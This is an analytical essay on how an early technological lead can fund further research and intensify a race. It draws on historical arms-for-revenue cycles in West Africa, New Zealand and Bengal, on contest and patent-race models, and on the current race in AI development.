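# How an early technological lead can pay for further research and speed up a race

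## The two feedback loops and the terms needed to describe them

A technological lead is the distance, in capability or in time, between the most advanced party in a field and its nearest rival. Some leads bring in money that helps extend them. A ruler whose army has better guns can take territory, tax it, and spend part of the revenue on even better guns. A company with a better product can earn more than its competitors and spend the difference on research. Historians have looked for this pattern in the history of gunpowder weapons, economists have studied it in markets for new products, and more recently researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) will show it in an extreme form.

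In the simplest form of the reinvestment loop, a technology brings its holder power or income, the holder spends some of the proceeds on research or equipment, the technology improves, and the lead grows. The loop can fail at any step. For example, a ruler may spend the new tax revenue on palaces, or the research may find nothing.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its own business as a loop of this kind. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that computing power makes better models possible, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Compute is the industry's word for the computing power used to build and run AI systems. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to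 more than $20 billion. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar adds feedback from real use to the loop, which shapes the company's research. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for this sort of improvement, which comes from making or using a technology, without separate research.

Those figures show that the company grew very fast, but not that its lead grew. If a competitor also roughly tripled its compute every year, the ratio between the two companies' compute would be the same in 2025 as in 2023. Revenue also didn't pay for all of the growth, since private capital and commercial partnerships contribute too. Part of the money that drives the loop therefore comes from people who expect the loop to continue.

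### When growth widens a lead

Suppose, for example, that the leader has a capability of 120 on some scale, the rival has 100, and both improve by 10% a year. After ten years the leader is at 311 and the rival at 259. The gap in raw units has widened from 20 to 52, but the leader is still 1.2 times as capable, and this ratio usually matters more in a war or a market. The rival also still reaches any given level a little under two years after the leader.

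If the leader improves by 15% a year while the rival stays at 10%, their scores after ten years are 485 and 259. The leader is then almost 1.9 times as capable, and the rival will need more than six more years to reach 485.

The rival normally has a reinvestment loop too, so the leader's loop matters mainly if it turns faster. It might turn faster because the leader reinvests a larger share of its income, gets more improvement for each unit it spends, or takes income from the rival by capturing its customers or provinces.

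Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential growth, and two parties with the same rate keep the same ratio indefinitely. The research organisation Forethought illustrates this with national economies: if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, it will be eight times British output a century later. In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises over time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a simple equation for it:

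$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a party's starting size, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. A party's growth rate at any moment is $k$ times its current size, so the larger party grows faster. If $k$ is 0.001, a rival that starts at 100 initially grows at 10% a year, while a leader that starts at 120 initially grows at 12%. After five years the leader has 300 and the rival 200. After eight years the leader has 3,000 and the rival 500, so the leader has gone from being 20% larger than the rival to six times its size.

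The curve can't be taken literally for long, because with these numbers the leader's size becomes infinite a few months into the ninth year, and real growth would hit some limit before that. But it shows how the leader can pull away even though both parties follow exactly the same rule and neither makes a mistake. Being ahead is enough under superexponential growth of this kind, provided that the rival can't borrow the leader's progress, whereas under exponential growth the leader would need some further advantage.

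### What the rival does

A rival that sees the leader pulling away usually responds. It may spend more to keep up, decide that the race is lost and spend less, or copy the leader. The table shows ten years of each response, again starting with the leader at 120 and the rival at 100, and with the leader improving by 15% a year.

| The rival's reply | The rival's yearly improvement | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's after ten years |
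|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 10% | 1.9 |
| Matches the leader | 15% | 1.2 |
| Gives up | 5% | 3.0 |
| Copies | 10%, plus one fifth of the gap | 1.25 |

In the last row, the leader invests more than the rival every year but gains little from it. A wider gap gives the rival more to copy, so the lead settles at a quarter. If the leader's own rate then fell to 10%, copying would gradually close the gap altogether.

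Diffusion is this spread of a technology from the leader to others, whether by copying, trade, spying or the movement of people. Forethought points out that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies, while the United States, at the frontier, had to discover new ones. Diffusion also affects the reinvestment loop. A leader often earns its income by selling the technology, but the sales that fund its next round of research may also shorten its lead, because a buyer can take a machine apart or, in the case of AI, train a new model on the outputs of the one it pays to use. A leader can refuse to sell, but then it gives up some of the income.

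Matching has a different effect, because it may provoke the leader to spend more. If the rival goes to 15%, the leader may go to 20%, and the rival may follow again. This is the rivalry loop, in which one party's spending makes a rival spend more, which makes the first spend more again. The ratio stays at 1.2 for as long as the rival keeps up, and both sides spend more each round.

Fear of falling behind is enough to start this loop. In a February 2026 newsletter, RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared the race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task a human can) to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners who can't communicate must each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each country might push ahead as fast as it can because slowing down could give the other a decisive edge. Or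 both might conclude that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of arriving first. Spending can rise before either government has gained anything from AGI.

A company can be in both loops at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its share prospectus in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve AI systems. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The plan is a reinvestment loop, and the threat from competitors is part of the case for it. This is one commentator's summary of a document written to sell shares, so it is better evidence of how the company explains its spending than of what would happen if it spent less.

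### First-mover advantages and arms races

Business researchers have long used a term that sounds like the same thing, "first-mover advantage", for the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. The term applies whether or not the benefit lasts, and often it doesn't. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists the advantages of entering late. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until the uncertainty about technology and customers has cleared. A change in technology may give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be too set in its habits to respond.

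Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, concludes that pioneers often do worse than firms that follow. An early position lasts only if the market has at least one of four features: technology that the pioneer can keep to itself, scarce resources that it can acquire before others, customers who find it costly to switch, or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. Lieberman judges that acquiring resources first is seldom worth much in practice. Rivals also have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer where technology moves quickly, which is evidence against the common intuition that a few months' head start must count for more in fast-moving fields.

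Lieberman also warns of two problems with the evidence. A pioneer's existing skills may explain both its early entry and its later success. And records often begin with the earliest firm to succeed, leaving out earlier ones that failed. Both problems also arise with armies and states, and they will affect any collection of famous cases in which a lead grew.

An arms race also differs from a reinvestment loop because the weapons don't have to earn money. Shortform's *What is Escalation?*, a summary of the idea from systems thinking, describes competitors who each want the biggest stock of something and respond to one another's increases until one gives up or collapses. This is the rivalry loop by itself, and if the competitors are equally matched, nobody's lead grows. The money for weapons can come from taxes or debt, and it can run out.

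A reinvestment loop can also run without an arms race, as when a monopolist with no serious competitor uses its profits to improve its product. The interesting cases combine both loops, because each can change the other. Extra spending by a rival may stop the leader from pulling away. It may also push the leader to do research sooner than it otherwise would, and so speed up the technology for everyone.

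### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive technology is one that could let its holder dominate its rivals, or that the competing parties believe could do so. The belief matters because parties choose their spending before they know what the technology will do. Two governments that both wrongly believe a weapon is decisive can still spend heavily in a race for it.

The strongest version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [their holder] to achieve complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what is sufficient changes over time, since a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening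 to destroy it, because the would-be ruler may also have to be safe from any attack that others can mount, now or later.

RAND's more recent term is "decisive economic advantage". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines it as a state of competition in which feedback within the economy makes an early lead reinforce itself. Gaps in productivity and income widen, the leader's constraints loosen and the follower's tighten. Barring a large outside shock, the follower could not feasibly restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". The model behind the definition tracks how good two competing economies' AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

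Bostrom's term describes how much power somebody holds at a given moment, while Sytsma's describes the direction in which a competition is moving and depends little on the size of the lead. A country with twice its rival's income has no decisive economic advantage if the gap halves every five years. A country that is 5% ahead could have one if its lead helps it pull further ahead and the rival cannot stop this in time.

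The two advantages also differ in what the winner can do. Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply the ability to compel anybody by force, and leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance. A decisive strategic advantage could produce an economic one, but an economic one could also grow out of a modest lead without any single breakthrough. It might even give the winner a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, a possibility Forethought explores for countries that outgrow the rest of the world.

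Sytsma is less consistent about permanence. Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the study's opening pages, but concludes that the outcome does not have to be permanent and that the state of competition can shift. The milder wording fits the study better, since some followers in its simulations avoid being left hopelessly behind even when they act late.

The definition is still demanding, and past leads give reason to doubt that many would meet it. A shorter essay by the same author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both gave way to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. How long this takes matters a good deal, because a lead that fades over fifty years may still decide a war in the tenth.

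Any technological lead raises three questions. Does it grow relative to the rival, after accounting for copying? Do rivals respond by spending more or less? Does it ever become decisive, in Bostrom's sense or Sytsma's? The answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, rivals may spend heavily to counter a lead that was already shrinking, and a lead may grow for decades without letting its holder dominate anyone.

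## How conquest and trade paid for more weapons

Somebody who profits from a weapon can spend the money on more weapons of the same kind or on improving it. Either can widen a lead at first. A rival can match a purchase by buying from the same seller, but can match an improvement only by copying or rediscovering it. In West Africa, New Zealand and India during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people who profited from force used the proceeds to buy more of it, and they spent nearly all of that money on quantity rather than improvement.

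### Guns for captives in West Africa

European traders began to sell guns in large numbers on the West African coast in the late seventeenth century, as the flintlock musket replaced an older type that worked badly in the tropics. The historians David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate that imports rose from about 20,000 guns a year in the 1680s to 200,000 a century later. Ships also carried away a growing number of enslaved people. According to the "gun-slave hypothesis", the two trends were connected because guns made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast, and the captors sold them for more guns and powder.

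Neighbouring states came under pressure to sell captives too, because they had little else to trade for guns and were easier targets without them. In 1701 the Asante, in what is now Ghana, won their independence from Denkyira, a more powerful neighbour, after getting firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 they claimed most of present-day Ghana, and they kept control of their northern territories by stopping arms from going there.

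Whatley (2018) tested the idea in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, using yearly figures for 1699 to 1807. A working paper of the same title (Whatley, 2017) describes the figures, which cover the gunpowder Britain shipped to Africa, all the goods British traders exchanged for captives, and the number of captives they bought. Gunpowder stands in for guns because the customs records didn't list guns separately.

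Powder and captives rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but two series that both grow for a century will usually correlate whatever the cause. Whatley therefore used a vector error-correction model, which estimates a long-run relationship among the series and then looks at what happens after one of them strays from it. In simplified form, the equation for captives is:

$$\Delta \ln S_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \text{(effects of recent changes in captives, powder and goods)} + \varepsilon_t$$

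Here $\Delta \ln S_t$ is roughly the percentage change in the number of captives bought in year $t$, $e_{t-1}$ is how far gunpowder was above its long-run level the year before, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part the model doesn't explain. A positive $\alpha$ means that extra powder in one year is followed by extra captives the next, as one would expect if people used the powder to take captives. A simple swap of powder for captives would show up within the same year.

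Whatley's first estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.12, but chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero about one time in five. Some British powder helped to capture people whom French or Portuguese traders bought, which obscures the relationship, so Whatley also weighted the powder by Britain's share of trade at its main slaving ports. This raised the estimate to 0.15, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An estimate of 0.15 means that if powder was 10% above its long-run level, the number of captives rose by about 1.5% the following year. There is stronger evidence for the link in the other direction, with powder shipments growing for two or three years after a rise in captives.

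Whatley's estimate for the whole cycle suggests that 1% more gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of about 0.5% over five years. The paper gives the increase as 50%, which would be absurdly large if taken literally, but its related five-year estimates of 36% and 40% come from a regression in which 40% means that 1% more powder goes with 0.4% more captives. An increase of 0.5% is still a big effect. If it held over a large enough range, doubling the powder would have raised the number of captives by about 40%.

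To test whether gunpowder's effect was causal, Whatley reran the model with 17 other types of imports in its place. Most had no significant effect. Wrought iron did, but that category may have included guns. Glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one group of textiles also had significant effects, even though glass, for example, is not used to capture people. About one false positive would be expected in 17 tests, so these three results weaken the case for a causal effect but don't rule it out.

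Whatley also looked for changes in powder exports that had nothing to do with events in Africa. When a European war ended, British powder makers had spare capacity and could sell cheaply to slave traders. Using this spare capacity to predict powder exports, Whatley gets a slightly larger effect than before. But the prediction is weak by the usual statistical standards, and peace also made the sea safer for slave ships, which could have increased the trade even without more gunpowder. An earlier version, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014), found the cycle only in the first half of the century, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of model.

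Many historians of Africa think the hypothesis is too simple. John Thornton argues that African rulers wanted more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own, and Philip Curtin argues that prisoners were often a by-product of political wars. Whatley's evidence that captures paid for powder is stronger than his evidence that powder caused more captures, and the stronger finding fits Thornton's and Curtin's views as well as his own. On balance, the statistics make a cycle plausible.

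National totals also can't show whose lead grew. Local histories are more useful for that, and they suggest that access to the coast mattered most. In 1794 guns were still rare in Futa Jallon, an inland state in the West African highlands, while nearly all of its Susu neighbours, who lived nearer the sea, had them.

The cycle was slow. The voyage from Britain to Africa and on to America took almost 300 days, so news of a good supply of captives generally affected British cargoes a year or more later. The cycle also depended on foreign buyers and factories. Whatley found no evidence that anybody in West Africa manufactured firearms in the eighteenth century, though blacksmiths repaired them. Parliament ended the British part of the slave trade in 1807, for reasons that had little to do with the balance of power in Africa.

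### Captives, potatoes and muskets in New Zealand

The Musket Wars, fought among Māori tribes from about 1818 into the 1830s, are a clearer example of a single leader gaining and losing an advantage. The leader was Ngāpuhi, a tribe in the far north whose territory included the Bay of Islands, the port that European ships visited most. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) describes Ngāpuhi's early position in the firearms trade as a near monopoly.

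Muskets gave little advantage at first. Ngāpuhi took a few into battle at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808 and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them with traditional weapons as they reloaded. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp and concluded that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

Muskets were expensive. In 1820 one cost up to 15 pigs or 200 baskets of potatoes, according to *Musket costs* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. Captives supplied much of the labour to pay for them. Raiders brought back some 2,000 people in 1818, and Hongi Hika captured another 2,000 in 1821. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* describes how he made captives grow potatoes and dress flax, which Ngāpuhi traded to visiting ships for muskets and powder. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, argues that guns in the early raids were meant for taking prisoners rather than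 killing, because prisoners could produce more goods to trade for guns.

The numbers that Bentley collects from visitors' estimates and shipping records show how fast the supply grew.

| Date | Muskets | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1818 | 35 | One Ngāpuhi expedition of 800 men |
| 1820 | About 500 | Bay of Islands |
| 1821 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Bay of Islands |
| January to mid-August 1830 | 2,120 | Exports from Sydney to New Zealand |
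| January to early December 1831 | 5,888 | Exports from Sydney to New Zealand |

Captives' labour paid for only some of the muskets. Hongi visited England in 1820, received presents from George IV and others, and exchanged most of them in Sydney for 300 muskets on the way home. That was between 15% and 30% of the muskets at the Bay of Islands in 1821. Later in 1821 he attacked Ngāti Pāoa, near modern Auckland, with about 1,000 guns against their 100. In 1823 he defeated Te Arawa at Rotorua, who reputedly had one gun.

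The advantage lasted a little over a decade. Other tribes also had labour and land, and from the late 1820s Sydney merchants wanted flax, which grew in many places outside Ngāpuhi control. At Hokianga in the early 1830s, a ton of cleaned flax bought two muskets. Firearms and related goods made up about two thirds of the value of Sydney's exports to Māori in 1831, and Hepburn-Roper counts over 18,000 muskets sent to New Zealand in the 1830s. Bentley estimates that Ngāpuhi had a musket for every warrior by 1830, but so did Ngāti Toa further south, and several other tribes caught up in 1831 and 1832. In the late 1820s and early 1830s, southern tribes defeated a series of heavily armed Ngāpuhi expeditions.

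Ngāpuhi could not practically keep guns from their neighbours, as the Asante did, because a ship could always sail to another harbour. The buying also had a natural end, because once every warrior had a musket, a second one added little. According to Te Ara, production could then return to normal. The trader Joel Polack thought people had less to fear from one another by then because "physical force is on an equal level", but as many as 20,000 people had already died.

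The guns hardly improved. Most were cheap muskets that Birmingham makers produced for export, although Māori buyers became choosier and bought better military models in the 1830s. Māori did improve how they used guns and defended against them. Ngāpuhi learned to load without a ramrod, and Hongi sheltered his musketeers inside a traditional wedge formation between volleys. Tribes also rebuilt their forts with trenches, firing positions and bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot. These changes to forts mostly helped defenders, so they reduced the value of a lead in muskets.

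The historian Angela Ballara has objected that muskets didn't cause these wars, which continued older quarrels and customs, and NZHistory includes this view in its overview of the period. Hongi's career partly supports her, because he wanted revenge for the relatives who died at Moremonui. But the trade in captives' produce, rather than an old grievance, explains how Ngāpuhi could pay for larger and more distant campaigns each time.

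### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company was a trading firm with its own soldiers. In June 1757 Robert Clive led about 1,000 Europeans and 2,000 Indian soldiers against the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. The ruler had an army of 50,000, but Clive had secretly agreed to put Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, on the throne. As a result, only about 12,000 of the ruler's men fought, according to Weapons and Warfare's *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760*. The historian K.M. Panikkar considered Plassey a transaction rather than a battle.

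Mir Jafar then paid the Company's men vast sums and let the Company collect taxes in 24 districts. The Company won another victory in 1764, and in August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of the whole province. Clive told the Company's directors to expect about £1.65 million a year after peacetime expenses. The Company spent much of its new income on soldiers, most of them Indians under a small number of European officers. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 100,000 soldiers.

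Every large power in India was trying to use military power to raise revenue that would fund more military power. Roy (2010) argues in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* that only the Company succeeded, raising its revenue and continuing to fight while several prominent Indian states shrank as they fought more battles. Roy gives two main reasons. First, Bengal and neighbouring Awadh were the richest regions in India, on river plains where an acre might yield up to four times as much as one in the dry interior. Second, Indian rulers often paid their commanders with tax concessions and rights over land, so each campaign left them with less revenue for the next. The Company instead offered landlords property rights they could sell, in return for accepting its control of taxes and armies.

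Better weapons explain less of the East India Company's success than its tax income does. Rulers such as Tipu Sultan of Mysore and Mahadaji Sindhia, a leader of the Maratha states, hired European officers and had cannon cast under European supervision. Roy points out that the two sides' military knowledge became more similar even as their results in battle grew further apart. The Company's rivals copied its methods but still fell behind because they could not match the tax income that paid for its regular soldiers. In New Zealand, copying closed the gap because the other tribes could also pay for weapons.

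The Company's finances were weak despite its conquests. The historian Michael Mann describes them as running out of control in both India and London in the second half of the eighteenth century, and in 1773 the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million from Parliament. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) emphasises that the 1765 grant brought the costs of governing as well as the taxes. Clive's forecast had assumed peace, but the Company was seldom at peace for long. Even so, Roy finds that it carried less debt relative to its income than its rivals did. This may have mattered more than whether it made a profit, because a state that is losing money can still win a long contest if its enemies run out of credit sooner.

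Indians bore much of the cost of conquest, so it could look affordable to the East India Company even when the total cost was far higher. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) uses the Company's budgets to estimate how much wealth its rule drained from India between 1757 and 1858. It counts both the land taxes and the army they paid for as part of the drain.

This loop lasted much longer than the one in New Zealand. After Plassey, the Company took about sixty years to break the Maratha states, its last rivals of comparable size. A large part of its own Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the British government, rather than a foreign competitor, took over the following year.

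### When conquest pays

A conqueror profits only if what it extracts, minus the cost of holding the territory, eventually exceeds the cost of the war. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) concludes that a ruthless enough invader can profit from occupying an industrial society. The evidence comes from the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Many liberal writers have thought such profit almost impossible in modern societies, where nationalism makes people hard to rule and trade offers an easier way to get rich.

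In Liberman's account, development helps the occupier because an industrial economy offers more ways to apply economic pressure and gives the inhabitants more to gain from cooperating. Liberman measures the conqueror's gain by comparing the share of output it extracts from an occupied country with the share it mobilises at home. Suppose that a country with an output of 100 conquers one with an output of 40 and can extract resources there at half the rate it does at home. It then has the equivalent of 120 to draw on. Liberman thinks that valuing a conquered country at half as much as a committed ally is, if anything, too low.

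But conquest paid badly when the occupier cared more about strategic position than income, wasn't willing to use enough force, left too early, or took a place with too little to extract. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza. That's a fair question, but these weren't rich industrial economies, so they don't really test the main claim.

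A more serious difficulty in connecting Liberman's finding to a growing lead is that an occupation can make money while the occupier's position gets worse. Germany extracted a great deal from the countries it occupied, but its invasions also gave it more enemies, whose combined resources were larger, and it lost both world wars.

The same comparison of income and costs fits the earlier cases surprisingly well. Ngāpuhi raiders took captives home and didn't have to govern the captives' lands, so they spent little on holding territory. West African captors passed their captives on to European ships. The Company had to hold territory, but it started with a province rich enough to cover much of the expense. Most of its Indian rivals had no such province, and war cost them more than it brought in.

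None of these loops improved the weapons much, and demand could even preserve old designs. *Nineteenth-century 'trade guns' in the Congo Estuary* (Macola, 2025) finds that African buyers there consistently preferred simple muzzle-loading muskets that European makers considered obsolete, and that such demand could prolong the use of old manufacturing methods. In New Zealand, buyers had good reasons to choose simple guns, which were cheaper and lighter and which they could repair with parts from other guns. A large and growing market for weapons could therefore exist for decades without producing much better ones. European rulers also spent heavily on guns for centuries, but the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that their wars did improve the guns.

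## How a rival changes what each side spends

In Hoffman's model in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, European rulers improved their guns because they were fighting for a prize that only one of them could win. Economists apply similar models to patent races, lobbying and lawsuits. In these models, a close rival usually makes each side spend more, but a rival who is far ahead can make further spending look pointless, and one who is far behind can make it unnecessary.

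### A contest for a prize

Suppose that two parties want a prize worth $P$, such as a province or a market. Each chooses how much effort to make, $z_1$ or $z_2$, measured in a common unit such as soldiers or hours of research. Party 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2}$$

so a party that makes twice its rival's effort wins two times out of three. A unit of effort costs party 1 $c_1$ and party 2 $c_2$, and the loser doesn't get its money back. (Many writers call $z$ spending and $c$ the cost of raising each unit of it.) Party 1's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs:

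$$\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2}P-c_1z_1$$

Party 1 should add effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs. Party 2 should do the same, which gives two conditions:

$$\frac{z_2P}{(z_1+z_2)^2}=c_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{z_1P}{(z_1+z_2)^2}=c_2$$

Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives the total effort:

$$z_1+z_2=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

Dividing one condition by the other shows that a party with half its rival's unit cost makes twice the effort.

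Suppose both parties start with a unit cost of 1. The leader reinvests in better methods, which cut its unit cost to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while the rival's stays at 1.

| Leader's unit cost | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Money each party pays | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25P | 0.25P | 0.50P | 0.25P | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44P | 0.22P | 0.67P | 0.22P | 1/3 |
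| 0.25 | 0.64P | 0.16P | 0.80P | 0.16P | 1/5 |

Total effort rises by 60% even though the rival's falls by more than a third. In every row, the two sides spend the same amount as each other, and their combined spending falls from 0.50P to 0.32P because the leader now gets four times as much for its money. Someone counting weapons would therefore think the contest was heating up, even though both sides were spending less.

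The rival's shrinking effort is an example of the discouragement effect, the tendency of a party that is far behind to spend less because it expects to lose. It comes from the way each party's best reply depends on the other's effort:

$$z_1=\sqrt{\frac{Pz_2}{c_1}}-z_2$$

For a party with a unit cost of 1, the best reply to a rival's effort of 0.04P is 0.16P. The best reply rises to 0.25P as the rival's effort rises to 0.25P, then falls back to 0.16P when the rival's effort reaches 0.64P, and is zero when the rival's effort is P or more. The best reply always peaks where the two efforts are equal. A party should therefore respond to a rival's increase by raising its own effort if it is ahead and cutting it if it is behind.

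A fixed cost of taking part can make the rival leave altogether. A navy needs dockyards before it can use its first ship, for example. Suppose that each party must decide whether to pay an entry cost $b$ before either chooses its effort. The rival then stays out if

$$b>P\left(\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2$$

where the right-hand side is its expected profit before paying to enter. In the three rows of the table this profit is 0.25P, 0.11P and 0.04P. If entry costs 0.10P, the rival quits once the leader's unit cost drops below about 0.46. Total effort just before that point is about 0.68P. Afterwards it is close to zero, since the leader can collect the prize with a token effort, unless it has to keep spending to stop the rival from coming back.

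### When better methods are for sale

The table takes the leader's improvements as given, but the same model can show who would pay for them. Suppose both parties have a unit cost of 1 and either can buy research that halves its own cost. The research is worth 0.19P to a party if its rival has not bought it, and 0.14P if the rival has.

If the research costs 0.10P, the rivalry loop takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by buying the research whatever the other does, but when both buy it, each is 0.10P poorer and has the same even chance of winning as before. Both now have a unit cost of 0.5, and total effort has doubled from 0.50P to P.

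The price of research determines whether the model produces an arms race between equals or a leader who pulls away. If the research costs 0.17P, only one party should buy it. That party is then ahead, and halving its own cost a second time is worth 0.20P to it, while a first halving is still worth only 0.14P to the rival. If each looks one step ahead, the leader buys again and the rival does not, so the lead grows. A third halving would be worth 0.15P to the leader, less than the research costs, so the buying stops there.

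If the rival copies the leader's methods when the leader's unit cost is 0.25, total effort rises from 0.80P to 2P, because the rival is no longer behind and so loses its reason to hold back.

These calculations assume that both sides know the value of the prize and can always raise the money. In laboratory contests, people typically spend more than the model predicts, and often more than the prize is worth. Real parties can also run out of money long before they lose interest, as the East India Company's Indian rivals did. From outside, a party that has run out of money looks much like one that has been discouraged, but a loan would help only the first to keep competing.

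### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who studied the causes of war between the two world wars, left the prize out entirely. His equations describe two countries whose stocks of arms, $x$ and $y$, respond to each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+g_2$$

Here $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms $a$ and $b$ measure fatigue, or how much the burden of a country's existing arms holds back further growth. The terms $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

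If $ab>kl$, fatigue outweighs reaction and arms settle at a steady level. If $kl>ab$ and both countries have grievances, arms grow without limit. For example, if both fatigue terms are 0.3, both grievances are 10 and both reaction terms are 0.2, each country's stock settles at 100. If the reaction terms are 0.4 instead, both stocks keep growing, at a rate that approaches 10% a year.

The condition depends on the product of the two reactions, so one restrained country can be enough to prevent a runaway race. If one country's reaction is 0.4 and the other's is 0.1, their stocks settle at 140 and 80, so the restrained country has to accept being well behind.

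Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. That is a fair description of their limits, since neither side in them ever gives up or considers what winning is worth. In the two-party contest, both sides do consider this, and their combined spending cannot exceed half the value of the prize. Runaway spending between careful planners therefore requires something the simple contest leaves out, such as a prize that grows during the race or a mistaken belief about what the rival is doing.

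### More competitors in a research race

Each party in a contest has less reason to try when there are more than two parties. If $n$ parties all have a unit cost of 1, each makes an effort of $(n-1)P/n^2$. A third party therefore lowers the effort of each of the other two from 0.25P to 0.22P but raises total effort from 0.50P to 0.67P.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found the same pattern in a race to make an invention. In the model, each firm pays for its research once, at the start. A larger budget gives it a better chance of success in every later year, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. As more firms join, each spends less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its research lowers the others' chances of winning.

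Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result for the individual firm. In their model firms pay for research continuously until somebody wins, in addition to any fixed cost at the start. The expected profits in the two models, before that fixed cost, are:

$$\text{Loury: } \frac{\lambda P}{\lambda+a+r}-x \qquad\qquad \text{Lee and Wilde: } \frac{\lambda P-x}{\lambda+a+r}$$

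Here $x$ is the firm's spending, $\lambda$ is the success rate that this spending buys, $a$ is its rivals' combined success rate and $r$ is its discount rate. In Loury's version, extra rivals make the firm less likely to win but don't change what it pays. In Lee and Wilde's, the firm also stops paying when a rival succeeds. Extra rivals reduce the value of still being in the race tomorrow, so the firm gains more by winning today and spends more to succeed sooner.

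For example, suppose a firm's rate of success is the square root of its spending, nobody discounts the future, and there is no fixed cost. Adding a third firm to a two-firm race then cuts each firm's budget by 11% in Loury's model and raises each firm's rate of spending by 44% in Lee and Wilde's. But in Lee and Wilde's model the race also ends 44% sooner on average, so each firm's expected total spending falls by a fifth. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because each firm expects to spend less in total in both models.

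Which version fits better depends on the technology. The cost of building a specialised factory is close to Loury's up-front payment, while researchers' salaries are close to Lee and Wilde's running cost. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that extra AI companies make each company race harder, as long as the extra companies don't add to the danger they all share.

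### Races in which the parties can see each other

As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm in these early models makes a single investment choice, so it can't slow down after its rival stumbles or speed up when the rival gets close. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole removed this restriction in 1983. They showed that if a leader can watch its rival and respond in time, even a small lead may make the rival drop out, which they called preemption. The race continues if the rival can overtake the leader before the leader can respond, which they called leapfrogging.

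*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) models a race between two players to collect 16 points of knowledge and win a prize of 20. In each round a player can gain nothing, buy one point for 0.2, or buy two points for 0.8. If both invest, each also gains one extra point by learning from the other.

If the players start level, the best strategy for both is to buy two points every round. They finish together after six rounds, having paid 4.8 each. If one starts two points ahead, the other should give up at once. The leader then buys one point a round and finishes after 14 rounds, at a total cost of 2.8. A small head start therefore more than doubles the time it takes to make the invention.

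A two-point lead is enough because a follower who sprints while the leader strolls gains only one point a round. A follower who starts one point behind can draw level before the leader reacts, but if the follower starts two points behind, the leader sees the gap narrow after one round and can sprint too.

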